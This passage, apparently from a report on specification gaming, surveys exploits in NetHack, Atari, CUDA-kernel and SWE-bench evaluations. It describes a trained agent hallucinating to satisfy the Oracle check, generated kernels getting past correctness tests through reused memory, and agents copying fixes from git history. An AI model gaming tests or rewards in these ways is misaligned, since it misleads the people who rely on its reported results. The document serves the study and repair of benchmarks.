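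The forecast about hand-crafted bots has held up well. In their report on the 2021 contest, Hambro and colleagues knew of no bot that had ascended in 3.6.6, and no hand-written bot seems to have won on 3.6.2 or any later version since. Ryan and colleagues count two bot ascensions before they began work on NetHack in 2020, both on an older version. Their count is slightly low, because krajj7's log lists three wins for BotHack and its modified versions alone. All of these wins came before the fixes.

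This is weaker evidence about difficulty than it may seem. After 2021, language models were improving so quickly that researchers had little reason to spend years writing a bot by hand, and a forecast that nobody will do something is more likely to come true if few people try.

The forecast about machine learning has not failed either, but it looks much less safe. Nobody has reported ten fair wins in a row with random characters. Even if Astra could win 90% of its games as a Valkyrie, the top of the range consistent with its three games, it would have only about a 35% chance of winning ten in a row, and winning as a Tourist or an Archaeologist would be harder. But the best result by a language model went from reaching dungeon level 3 to winning the game in less than two years.

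The two predictions have also become hard to distinguish. The argument against hand-written bots was that NetHack has too many special cases for a programmer to cover, such as the castle that defeated Demonia. Astra wrote its own helper programs, and could presumably write another for a situation they did not handle. If an AI model wrote a complete symbolic bot in this way, and the bot then won ten games without further help from the model, it would meet NLE's definition using rules written by a model instead of a programmer.

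## A trained agent that exploited NetHack's hallucination effect, 2023

People devised every exploit described so far, even when a program carried it out. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), researchers at Meta and at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, trained an agent that learned an exploit nobody had planned. Its task was to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down in the dungeon. The agent stayed on the first level, ate a corpse that made its hero hallucinate, and waited until another monster looked like the Oracle. The task's reward function counted this as a success.

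### The Oracle task

NLE, the research interface to NetHack 3.6.6, comes with seven small tasks, and finding the Oracle is the hardest. The game places her on a random level from the fifth to the ninth. Küttler and colleagues explain that an agent has to go down several staircases and often search each level thoroughly. Their trained agents found her only once, in a lucky Valkyrie game, and on average barely left the first level.

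In the Motif experiments, an agent earned 50 points for reaching the Oracle and nothing for any earlier step, which made the task hard to learn. An agent that learns by trial and error has to reach the Oracle by accident at least once before it can learn how it got there, and a hero played by a beginner almost never gets that far.

According to D'Oro, in *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, the task ends in success if the Oracle's symbol is in a cell near the hero's. NLE gives the agent a map in which every kind of monster has its own number, which distinguishes the Oracle from the many other characters that players see as an @. The test therefore depends on what the hero sees, which normally matches what is there.

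Meta AI's announcement of NLE, *NetHack Learning Environment to advance deep reinforcement learning*, calls the seven tasks "only proxy tasks" for the larger goal of solving the game. The Oracle task, in turn, used the symbol on the map as a proxy for the Oracle.

### How Motif works

Motif adds a second reward that an agent can earn long before it finds the Oracle. NetHack shows a short message, such as "You kill the newt!", on 10% to 20% of its screens, and Motif rewards the agent for messages that a language model rates as good signs. The language model never chooses the agent's actions.

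The method has three steps:

1. **Compare messages.** The researchers collected messages from games played by an ordinary trained agent and put them into 500,000 pairs. They asked Llama 2, a language model from Meta, which message in each pair showed better play, or whether neither did. The prompt suggested killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs as examples of good play.
2. **Fit a reward model.** They trained a small neural network to give each message a number, r, that agreed with the language model's choices as closely as possible.
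3. **Train the agent.** They used reinforcement learning to make an agent collect as much reward as it could, counting both the reward for messages and the reward for the task.

In one comparison, Llama 2 preferred a message about a staircase and an orcish helmet to "It's solid stone", because a staircase might lead to progress. The reward model turns such choices into numbers with this formula:

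P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

If message A has a value of 2 and message B a value of 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that the language model chooses A. Training adjusts the values until these probabilities fit the recorded choices.

The researchers then rescaled the values to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. They paid nothing for messages in the lower half of the range, and reduced the payment each time a message came up again in the same game:

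message reward = r / N³,

where N is the number of times the message has appeared. The second appearance earns an eighth of the full amount and the third a twenty-seventh. Even endless repetition would earn only about 1.2 times as much as the first appearance, so farming a message is hardly worthwhile. In a different task, where the agent was rewarded for its in-game score, removing this rule led to endless loops in which the agent kept trying to use objects that it had no action for.

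For the Oracle task, the agent's total reward was

total reward = 0.1 × message reward + 10 × task reward.

Reaching the Oracle was therefore worth 10 × 50 = 500, as much as 5,000 new messages one standard deviation above average, which were worth 0.1 each. But until the agent first reached the Oracle, nearly all its useful feedback came from the messages.

### What the agent learned

Klissarov and colleagues compared agents trained on each reward alone and on both together. They also tried several established methods that give an agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations.

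| Reward used in training | Success in the Oracle task |
|---|---|
| Task reward alone | None |
| Task reward with a bonus for novelty | No meaningful progress |
| Message reward alone | None |
| Message reward and task reward | About 30% |

The 30% result looked like a breakthrough because nobody had previously reported meaningful progress on this task without recordings of human play. But when the researchers examined the successful games, they found that the agent almost never went past the first level.

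The agent had learned to stay alive there for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a kind of fungus. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which makes the hero hallucinate. A hallucinating hero sees each monster as a randomly chosen one, so an ordinary monster may look like a yeti and then a dragon. The agent normally attacked monsters, but now it left the nearest one alone. Eventually that monster looked like the Oracle, and the task ended in success.

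One reader who knew the game well doubted that this could work 30% of the time. NetHack has about 385 types of monster, so the chance of seeing the Oracle on any turn is about 1 in 385. The hero would have to stand beside a monster for about 137 turns to have a 30% chance of seeing the Oracle, and a weak hero would rarely survive that long.

One of the lead authors looked into this and found that the agent was pressing Enter, which makes the game draw new hallucinations without letting a turn pass, so the monster cannot attack. The agent needed about 385 presses on average, and about 1,150 would give it a 95% chance of success. NLE's small penalty for actions that take no game time hardly mattered, because the agent lost less than 0.4 points over 385 presses and gained 50 for success.

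Pressing Enter gave this agent free random draws, as bumping into a wall did for SWAGGINZZZ. The separate random number generator for the display, added in 3.6.2, did not prevent the exploit. It stops players from using the screen to manipulate the game, but success in the Oracle task was measured by what the screen showed.

### Closing the route

Klissarov and colleagues tested whether Motif could also solve the task as intended by making a version called "oracle-sober", in which standing by the Oracle counted only if the hero was not hallucinating. New agents trained on it with both rewards still succeeded, though less often than before. Agents trained on the message reward alone did slightly better than the methods without Motif.

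Nobody made this kind of comparison for BotHack's pudding farm. The comparison here shows that Motif was a real improvement, since agents trained with it could learn to reach the actual Oracle, but that the original 30% overstated how well they could do so. The result applies to the training method, not to the agent that had learned to hallucinate, which would probably have scored close to zero on the new version because it hardly ever left the first level.

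The researchers thought a better prompt could raise the honest success rate. Two branches lead down from the dungeon's early levels, and the Oracle is in only one of them. The language model's instructions did not include this fact, so the message reward gave the agent no reason to prefer the Oracle's branch.

### Misalignment by composition

The researchers call the general phenomenon "misalignment by composition". It occurs when an agent behaves acceptably if trained on either of two rewards alone, but becomes misaligned, behaving in a way its designers did not want, if trained on their sum.

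The message reward seems to have encouraged sensible play. Agents trained on it alone lived longer and fought more monsters than agents trained on the game's score. They were also less likely to kill their own pet, which is useful to a player but earns points when killed. They did so in about 33% of games, though this figure varied a lot between training runs, compared with 99% for agents trained on score.

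The paper's list of the messages that the reward model valued most suggests how the two rewards combined to produce the exploit:

| Step in the exploit | Effect of the message reward | Effect of the task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving on the first level | Rewards exploring and fighting | None |
| Killing the yellow mold | Rewards kills | None |
| Eating the corpse | Rewards messages that offer a corpse to eat | None |
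| Sparing the next monster | Discourages it, since hits and kills earn more | Encourages it once the agent has learned where it leads |
| Standing beside the apparent Oracle | None | Pays 50 points |

In practice, the exploit required both rewards. An agent trained only on the task reward never learned to survive, find a mold and eat it, so it never discovered that hallucinating could earn that reward. An agent trained only on the message reward could have eaten a yellow mold, but had no reason to stand beside a monster and press Enter.

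Even so, the two rewards were not equally at fault. The task reward would have gone to any agent that hallucinated an Oracle. Training on this reward alone looked harmless only because the resulting agent, whose behaviour D'Oro describes as "incompetent", was too weak to find the flaw. On this view, the message reward only made the agent skilled enough to find an existing flaw, and any other source of skill might have done the same.

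Some of the evidence supports this view. Agents trained with the largest version of Llama 2 succeeded much more consistently in the Oracle task than those trained with the two smaller versions. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 cases of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, draw a similar lesson. They note that earlier algorithms had not found this exploit, and warn against assuming that any environment is free of them, because a more capable search may find what a weaker one missed. (They give the agent's success rate as 40%, but the original paper reports about 30%.)

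However, a skilled agent with a flawed task reward did not always exploit the hallucination. Klissarov and colleagues also tried a prompt with nearly the same meaning, in which they asked the language model to comment on its uncertainty and wrote "messages" instead of "descriptions". Agents trained with the two prompts did about equally well at getting a high score. But in the Oracle task, the agent trained with the new wording descended the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle, even though the hallucination would still have earned the reward.

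This is the best argument for the researchers' term. The two prompts produced agents of similar general ability, so the difference must have come from the particular behaviour that each message reward encouraged, or from chance in training. One message reward may have encouraged descending a little more, so that its agent met the Oracle before it learned to use the mold. With only one rewording, nobody can tell which change in the prompt mattered, or whether another set of training runs would have produced the same result.

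Changing either reward removed the exploit, but changing the task reward was more reliable. The oracle-sober version gave no points for hallucinations, whatever the agent had learned. Under the new prompt they were still worth 50 points, so an agent in a later training run could still have found the exploit. "Misalignment by composition" describes well how the agent came to use the flaw, but the term can distract from the fact that the flaw was in the task reward.

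D'Oro suspected that similar problems might arise in chatbots, because developers often train them on several rewards at once. The NetHack experiment does not test this, but it does show that checking the behaviour each reward produces separately can miss a problem, since neither agent trained on only one reward used the exploit.

### Reruns and later versions

The main rerun of the experiment came a year later, when Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) used Motif's published code with newer Llama models in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*. Agents with only the task reward again failed completely, while those with Motif succeeded in a substantial share of games. This time a small language model did about as well as one nearly nine times its size, so the earlier advantage of large models may have been specific to Llama 2.

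Zheng and colleagues also tested a reward that used no language model. It compared the words in the game's messages with the words in a description of the goal, and agents trained with it came close to Motif's results. This suggests that agents could succeed in the Oracle task without the language model's judgement. It is less clear whether they could learn the exploit without it, because the success rates counted real and hallucinated Oracles alike. The researchers knew that agents could exploit the task, but kept it "for completeness" and because they still considered it challenging.

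Several members of the original team chose a different test for their next system, *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024). The agent has to reach the Oracle's level instead of standing next to her symbol. Hallucination changes how monsters look but not which level the hero is on, so eating a yellow mold no longer helps. The new test is easier in one respect, because an agent can pass it without finding the Oracle, but the agent has to make the journey that the original task was supposed to require.

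## An item-duplication bug found by an AI model, 2026

In August 2026 Joseph Thacker, a security researcher, asked OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Daybreak Blue to find a bug in NetHack 5.0 that would break the game in some spectacular way. The model found a suitable one within a few hours. The Motif agent, by contrast, had come across its exploit by trial and error without being asked to look for one. The new bug let Thacker copy rare items, including wands of wishing, on the NAO server. The game ended with 29,926,212 points, the highest score on the server's list for version 5.0.

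### The search for a crash

The idea came from a player called Demo, who has won NetHack and its variants around 300 times. Nearly every year, Demo entered the Junethack tournament with a "hacked run", a game that used bugs Demo had found during the previous year. Thacker wanted to do the same but was less skilled at finding deep bugs in code, so he had the model search for one.

The model found an overflow bug, like the one in eit_brad's score in 2003, but this time the program reserved too little memory, wrote past the end of it and crashed. The bug was useful because a player could trigger it at any moment, while many other bugs crash a game only during particular actions.

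Thacker chose the goal, and the model found the bug. Demo also deserves some of the credit for wondering a year earlier whether the same part of the program had a fault. Thacker does not say whether the model had this hint. The hint would have made the search much easier, so the few hours the search took are a poor measure of what the model could do alone.

The model did what its user asked, so this was not specification gaming. Thacker doesn't describe the model playing the game, although the account on NAO was called rez0bot.

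### Why a crash could copy an item

NetHack stores a running game in several files. It saves a level when the hero leaves it and saves the hero's belongings separately. If the game crashes, a recovery program rebuilds it from the latest files.

This can go wrong if the files date from different moments. Suppose the hero leaves a lamp on the floor and goes to another level. The program saves the old level with the lamp on the floor. If it crashes before updating its record of the hero's belongings, that record still lists the lamp in the hero's pack. The recovery program combines the two files, and the hero now has one lamp in the pack and another on the floor of the old level.

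A bank would have the same problem if its computer failed during a transfer, after adding the money to one account but before taking it from the other. Databases prevent this by ensuring that either both changes happen or neither does.

An accidental crash would rarely come at the right moment to duplicate an item, but a player who can crash the game at will can time the crash to do so.

Players already knew that mismatched files could duplicate money, items, pets and monsters. According to NetHackWiki, someone with access to the game's files can do this by replacing a level with an older copy, which the wiki considers definitely cheating. File permissions prevent it on a public server, and NetHack also checks whether a level file belongs to the running game. If the check fails, the hero dies of "trickery".

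Neither safeguard stopped Thacker. Thacker did not need access to the files because the recovery program handled them, and the check presumably found nothing wrong because the files came from the same game.

Recovery is still useful because a game can take many hours and a dropped connection could otherwise destroy it. Players on NAO can ask the administrators for help after a crash. If a player loses the connection and no administrator is available, the server automatically tries to recover the game after 30 minutes.

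### Wishes, complaints and two fixes

Thacker used the method on NAO to copy charged wands of wishing and unique artifacts.

The DevTeam had made wishes scarcer in this version. According to NetHack Wiki's *NetHack 5.0.0*, a wand of wishing now starts with one charge and recharging can add only one more, so the castle's wand normally gives two wishes. But the limit applies to each wand separately, so ten copies of a new wand could give up to twenty wishes.

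NAO announces wishes in the players' chat channel, so people soon noticed. One wrote, "I don't understand how all of that is possible." Others were annoyed and alerted the developers, who fixed the bug while Thacker was still playing.

The server's administrators have commented only in a short notice on NAO, dated 16 August, in which they thank "security researcher rez0", Thacker's online name, for reporting an overflow bug that led to a fix. A later addition mentions a "second exploitable bug" on 20 August. Thacker describes the second fix as closing a way round the first, which is probably the bug the administrators meant. If so, the first fix was incomplete, and players could have got round it for up to four days.

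According to the notice, Thacker's report prompted the first fix, while Thacker's own post gives more weight to the complaints. Both may have played a part. The attention the wishes drew certainly helped, and a player who copied a few useful items without making any wishes might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

NAO had offered NetHack 5.0.0 since 3 May, so the bug was probably exploitable there for about 15 weeks. The NetHack DevTeam warned at release that a ".0" version might contain bugs. Version 5.0 kept the main restrictions on pudding farming, but these did not prevent the duplication bug, which was in a different part of the program.

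Duplication needed both a crash and a mismatch between the saved files. NAO's notice mentions only the overflow, which caused the crash. If the developers did not also change how the game saves its files, another well-timed crash could duplicate items.

The NetHack DevTeam's *Bugs Lists* includes several other faults in how 5.0.0 saves and recovers games, all marked as fixed for the next release. In one, the program saved no recovery checkpoint until the hero first changed level. None of the entries clearly matches Thacker's bug, but the DevTeam keeps a separate list for bugs that might spoil the game for players who read about them.

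### From dilithium to krakens

Thacker had planned to set a record score by copying dilithium crystals, the gems that SWAGGINZZZ's team had also considered. Each is worth 4,500 points if the hero escapes the dungeon or ascends. The pile would grow quickly because the copies can be copied too. If each crash doubled the whole pile, five crystals would become 10,240 after 11 crashes, worth about 46 million points.

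The developers fixed the bug before Thacker could do this. The hero still had some wishes and many scrolls, but no longer had enough wishes to collect a large number of crystals directly. Thacker wished for magic markers, which can write new scrolls, and used them to make cursed scrolls of genocide. An ordinary scroll of genocide wipes out a chosen species, while a cursed one creates several monsters of that species around the hero. One of Thacker's screenshots shows 603 of these cursed scrolls in the hero's pack.

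Thacker used them to summon krakens. NetHack Wiki's *Kraken* gives their base value as 1,574 experience points, the sixth highest of any monster. Since the score rises by four times the experience value, each kill brings

4 × 1,574 = 6,296 points.

That is about seven times as much as a black pudding brought in the old farms.

If the whole score had come from krakens at this rate, Thacker would have needed to kill about 4,750 of them. The true number was probably lower, because other things also earn points and a monster above its species' usual level is worth more. If the hero ascended, the score for kills would also have doubled.

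Most of the experience points a kraken is worth are a bonus for danger. The formula in NetHack Wiki's *Experience points* adds 1,000 points for a sea monster that can drown its victims, unless the hero can breathe underwater. The bonus depends on the attacks the species has, so it still applies when the kraken is on dry land and can't drown anyone. Krakens are also very slow, and out of water they become frightened and try to flee. A player who summons them on land therefore gets the full reward for a much less dangerous fight.

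The score and its place on the list come from Thacker's account, while NAO's notice confirms the bug report and the fixes. Thacker does not claim to have won the game, whereas Kenny's agent ascended the following month.

### Farming under the rules of NetHack 5.0

Players had farmed krakens long before this by a different method. In version 3.4.3, according to NetHack Wiki's *Farming*, they trapped a kraken on dry land, then repeatedly killed it and revived its corpse with magic. This required only one kraken, and a player could automate it by pasting in commands.

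Version 3.6.0 stopped this by preventing krakens from reviving on land. It also reduced the experience for killing monsters that a player had cloned or revived. The first 20 kills of a species still earn the full amount, but the reward then halves in stages, reaching 1/64 of that amount from the 241st kill onwards.

This rule did not reduce Thacker's score, because a scroll creates new monsters and every kraken therefore earned the full amount. If the krakens had been revived, the first 240 kills would have been worth about 51 at the full rate, and the next 4,510 about 70 more. All 4,750 would then have earned as much as 121 new krakens, or about 760,000 points instead of 30 million.

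Several other kinds of farming still work. The wiki's guide to them was written mostly for the 3.6 versions, but none of the 5.0 changes it lists completely prevents any of them.

| Source of monsters | What a farmer can still gain | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing gremlins | Corpses to sacrifice | No random items from clones, and less and less experience |
| Reviving Medusa | Experience | The reward shrinks with repeated kills |
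| Looting a throne while confused | Some extra monsters | Each attempt takes a turn, and each monster has a 10% chance of ending the supply |
| Animals summoned by a werecreature | Items, food and sacrifices | Slow to set up, and the hero catches lycanthropy |
| Giants at the Valkyrie's quest home | Strength and random items | Only for Valkyries |
| Guards called to a vault | Random items | Most characters suffer a penalty for murder |
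| Krakens summoned by scroll | Full experience | The supply of cursed scrolls |

The changes in 5.0 mostly reduce what players gain from farming monsters. Players can no longer build up as much luck as they like by sacrificing many weak monsters, and each artifact a god may give now requires a sacrifice of a certain value. This makes the gremlins and the werecreature's jackals less useful. Most monsters also no longer leave food as a random item.

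Gremlin farmers use a ring of conflict to make the gremlins fight each other, but the ring now affects only monsters that can see the hero.

One change made kraken farming slightly more dangerous. Frightened monsters now attack when cornered, and a kraken on a crowded level has nowhere to flee. This would hardly trouble a hero with many wishes, who could have excellent armour and weapons.

None of the listed changes reduces the points for killing newly summoned monsters. In a normal game this hardly matters, because scrolls of genocide are scarce and most players would rather use one to get rid of a dangerous species. Even killing 20 krakens would earn only about 126,000 points. The scarcity of the scrolls normally limits this kind of farming, but the duplication bug made them plentiful.

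The kraken kills were therefore ordinary farming and would have worked just as well on a server without the bug. But a player who didn't use the bug could hardly have collected enough scrolls to do it. The score is good evidence that NetHack 5.0 still rewards large-scale farming, but not that a player can reach 30 million points by farming alone.

### What the fixes left in place

The fixes prevented further copying, but the hero kept the remaining wishes and scrolls, and Thacker used them to score points after the first fix. To undo the exploit completely, the administrators would have had to delete the copied items, restore the game to its state before the first crash, or end the game.

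They also left the score on the list. Thacker writes that NAO lets "hacked runs like this live on in infamy on the leaderboard", and praises the developers for their good humour. The decision fits the community's long habit of treating such games, including Berry's record at Junethack, as a kind of performance.

There is a reasonable case against leaving the score in place. Other players on the list had to earn their wishes, and a newcomer can't tell from the top score alone that it depended on a bug. NetHackWiki describes exploiting a bug as "probably cheating", but distinguishes this from discovering one. Thacker did both and also reported the bug.

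Deleting the entry would have hidden an unusually well-documented exploit and might have discouraged the next person from reporting one. A label beside the score would have avoided both problems.

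## What happened to scores when other benchmarks were fixed

Apart from the Motif experiment, the NetHack cases show little about how much of a result depended on the exploit. Researchers have measured this for Atari games, GPU code and software repair by testing the same method, or a closely related one, with and without the exploit available.

### The Brute and sticky actions

The Arcade Learning Environment, introduced in 2013, lets a program play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. The program receives the screen image and chooses joystick actions to score as many points as it can. Researchers have used the environment in hundreds of papers.

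The console had no source of random numbers, and the emulator (the program that imitates the console) did not add one. Every game began in the same state, and the same actions always led to the same result. A program could therefore get a high score by memorising a good sequence of actions, without learning to respond to what was on the screen.

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested a program called the Brute, which some of them had written to do this. It keeps a tree of the sequences it has tried and the points they earned. Because nothing in the games is random, one attempt is enough to show how many points a sequence earns. The Brute follows the best sequence so far and occasionally tries a random action in case it scores higher. In an earlier comparison, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

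To stop this, Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions. At every step, the emulator has a 25% chance of ignoring the program's new choice and repeating the previous action:

action carried out = new choice, with probability 0.75, or previous action, with probability 0.25.

A program that keeps pressing the same button is unaffected, but each change of action has only a 75% chance of taking effect on time. If a memorised sequence changes action 20 times, the chance that all 20 happen on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. After one late move, the rest of the sequence may no longer suit the state of the game, whereas a program that responds to the screen can correct for the delay.

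The researchers compared the Brute with two learning methods. DQN trains a neural network to estimate from the screen how many points each action will lead to. Sarsa makes similar estimates with a simpler formula, based on hand-designed features of the picture. Each program trained for 50 million frames, once without sticky actions and once with them. The scores are averages over the last 100 games of training.

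| Game | The Brute | Sarsa | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

The Brute lost between 62% and 100% of its score. In Asterix and Space Invaders it fell from first place to last. Sarsa lost between 1% and 19%, while DQN lost at most 11% and did slightly better in two games.

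If sticky actions had simply made the games harder, the scores of the learning methods, DQN and Sarsa, should also have fallen a long way. The Brute had a chance to adapt too, since it trained with sticky actions, using a version that estimated how likely each outcome was.

*Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning research, repeated the comparison using DQN and Rainbow, a stronger variant. Sticky actions usually lowered both agents' scores, but Rainbow still scored higher. The framework's developers turned sticky actions on by default.

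Some earlier fixes were weaker. One made the emulator wait a random number of frames before the program could act. The wait changes only the start of the game, much like the random starting seed that failed to stop Adeon on NAO. Machado and colleagues report that programs like the Brute still do well with it. In Freeway, the wait makes no difference.

### Go-Explore

Go-Explore also exploited the emulator's predictability, but only during training. Its developers were working on games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player must do many things correctly before scoring any points. A program that always starts from the beginning rarely gets far enough to learn anything.

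The method has two stages:

1. **Explore.** The program returns to a place it has already reached by loading a saved state of the game, then tries random actions. Any new place it finds becomes another possible starting point.
2. **Train.** The best run from the first stage becomes a model for a neural network. The network first practises from a point near the end of the run. Once it does well from there, training moves the starting point earlier, until the network can play the whole game.

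The first stage relies on perfect repetition and produces a fixed list of actions, which would be as fragile as the Brute's. The second stage turns that list into a player that can cope with surprises.

*Go-Explore* (2019) reports scores from tests with both sticky actions and random waits. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, its trained players averaged 43,763 points, and 666,474 when the developers gave the method some knowledge of the game. Most of the other methods listed scored under 4,000. In *Pitfall*, Go-Explore averaged 59,494, while most of the others scored zero or less.

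The reported scores therefore didn't come from a predictable test. The comparison with other methods is weaker, because many rivals had to handle randomness throughout their training and Go-Explore did not. Whether that is unfair depends on the purpose. A robot trained in a simulator may reasonably use every convenience the simulator offers, as long as it then works in the real world. But the scores don't show that the 2019 method could have explored a game it couldn't rewind.

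*First return, then explore* (2020) partly addressed this. In one version of the method, a trained network plays its way back to a chosen place instead of loading a saved state. The developers again tested everything with both sticky actions and random waits.

Antithesis's search for winning NetHack games resembles only the exploring stage, since it does not train a player.

### Sakana AI's fast GPU code

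A GPU is a chip that does many calculations at once, and a kernel is a small program that runs on it. Faster kernels make AI systems cheaper to train and use, but few people can write them well. On 20 February 2025, the company Sakana AI announced a system that automatically wrote kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's framework for programming its GPUs.

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several language models proposed kernels for an operation that already existed in PyTorch, a widely used AI library. A test program ran each kernel, compared its output with PyTorch's and measured its speed. The system then showed the models up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and asked for more. Over many rounds, this favoured whatever the test program recorded as correct and fast.

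The team used KernelBench, a set of 250 operations. They reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's for 186 of them, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times. The median over all 250 was 1.34 times. They claimed speed-ups of 50 times or more for a few operations.

Outside analysts could not confirm the large speed-ups, according to the news story *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). In an update on 22 February, reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), Sakana AI thanked a reader called main_horse for discovering that the system had found a way to "cheat". In a number of cases, it had used "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" to avoid the correctness check.

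*Kevin* (2025), a paper about training a model to write kernels, describes a flaw in KernelBench that fits this account. The test program ran PyTorch's version first and left the correct answer in memory, and the new kernel could then receive the same memory for its output. A kernel that calculated only part of the answer could therefore pass, because the rest was already there. Calculating less takes less time, so a search for speed would tend to find such kernels. Kevin's developers fixed the flaw by running the new kernel before PyTorch's.

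Seven months after the announcement, the company published a revised system and a tougher set of tests in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The revised system's average speed-up on 200 of the KernelBench tasks was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times without the tasks with known flaws. PyTorch's own speed counts as 1, so the average gain fell from 2.13 to 0.49, or 23% of the original gain.

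Some of the excluded kernels had apparent speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, and a few such values can greatly raise an average. Suppose 98 kernels run 1.5 times as fast as PyTorch and two seem to run 100 times as fast. The average is (98 × 1.5 + 2 × 100) / 100 = 3.47, but the median is still 1.5. The original median of 1.52 is therefore not directly comparable with the corrected average of 1.49, and their closeness does not show that the first report was nearly right.

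The comparison is also limited because the revised system used newer language models, so 3.13 is not a corrected version of any figure from February. In addition, the team removed flawed tasks instead of repairing and rerunning them. The system might have found legitimate improvements on some of those tasks if cheating had been impossible.

Reused memory was not the only flaw. Some tasks produced numbers so small that a wrong answer fell within the permitted error. In others, the output hardly varied with the input, or PyTorch's version was needlessly slow. Every task used only one size and type of input, so a kernel could pass without working on any other. Sakana AI's new tests vary the inputs and starting values and measure speed in several ways. On these tests, the revised system found kernels up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch's, so the approach produced real gains.

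The project's web page no longer includes the original claims and now summarizes the revised paper, Sakana AI's *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*.

KernelBench's developers made repairs too. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* explains that dozens of tasks finished within microseconds, so the measured time could be mostly the delay in starting a kernel. The developers also added an automatic check for suspiciously fast results.

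Language models produce kernels of this kind even with such checks. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a newer benchmark, rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total, as exploits. The most common trick was to calculate with less precise numbers than the task required. In 67 cases, the kernel saved a correct answer during the correctness check and returned it during the speed test.

### Software repair and the answers in the history

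SWE-bench tests whether an AI agent can fix real bugs that people have already fixed in open-source projects. The agent receives the bug report and the project's code from before the fix, and it passes if its changes satisfy hidden tests. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human reviewers have checked.

Most of these projects use git, a program that records each change to the code as a "commit". To prepare a task, the benchmark's builders set the project back to the commit just before the fix. But git keeps the later commits, so an agent could search the history for the fix and copy it.

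Users reported the leak in September 2025. Members of the SWE-bench team replied on Hacker News that it was "a classic bug". They said they had thought their code removed future commits, and that they had now patched the bug. One added that the problem seemed to affect only more recent models.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the commit history while working on a bug in Django, a web framework. The model found a commit that fixed the bug, noted that the fix was not yet in its copy of the code, and reproduced the change exactly, including the programmers' comments.

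The clearest measurement of the leak's effect comes from SWE-Bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark with the same problem. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran 17 models on two versions of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. One was the official version, and the other had the later commits removed but the working code unchanged. They blocked internet access in both and repeated the main benchmark runs five times, so chance had little influence on the averages.

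| Model | Tasks solved with later commits | Tasks solved without them | Share of score left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.75% | 43.39% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.45% | 50.58% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67% | 50.01% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90% | 56.58% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.00% | 54.50% | 101% |

The other 12 models' new scores were between 97% and 101% of their old ones. Each score has a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points, so most of these changes could be due to chance.

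The fix changed the order of the models much more than it changed the typical score. Qwen3-Coder Next fell from third place to last, and Opus 4.6 from fourth to eighth. Anyone who had used the official version to choose between models could have chosen poorly, even though the leak barely affected most models.

Gupta and colleagues also counted the successful runs in which an agent had opened the exact commit with the fix. For GPT-5.4 these made up 5.33% of all tasks, but its score fell by only 3.32 points, presumably because it could have solved some of those tasks anyway. For Opus 4.6 the score fell by more than the count, probably because the count missed other ways of finding the fix, such as reading a later commit that contained the same change.

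How much a model gained also depended on its instructions. Under the normal instructions, Qwen3.6 27B scored 51.40% on the official version and 49.68% without the later commits. When the researchers told it to inspect the project's history before editing any file, its score on the official version rose to 66.81%. Removing the later commits therefore made little difference under the normal instructions because the model rarely looked in the history, even though there was more to find there.

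### Incomplete repairs

The original SWE-bench repair was not applied to every related benchmark. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), which includes 300 tasks in various programming languages from SWE-bench Multilingual, reports that the preparation code removed later commits from Python projects but not from the others. None of the eight models tested scored higher after those commits were removed. Opus 4.7 lost 8 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2. The results come from single runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

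Agents with internet access could also look for the answer online. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes an agent that tried to download the project from GitHub after the company had cleaned up the local copy. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain, who works at the code-editor company Cursor, closed both routes by replacing each project's history with a single commit and blocking nearly all internet access. On SWE-Bench Pro, the score of Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

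An AI auditor that Jain used judged that Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of its successful runs, or about 55 of every 100 tasks. Without access to the answers, its score fell by only 14 points. If the auditor was right, the model could have solved roughly three-quarters of the tasks where it looked up the fix by itself. A copied answer therefore doesn't show whether an agent could have solved the problem.

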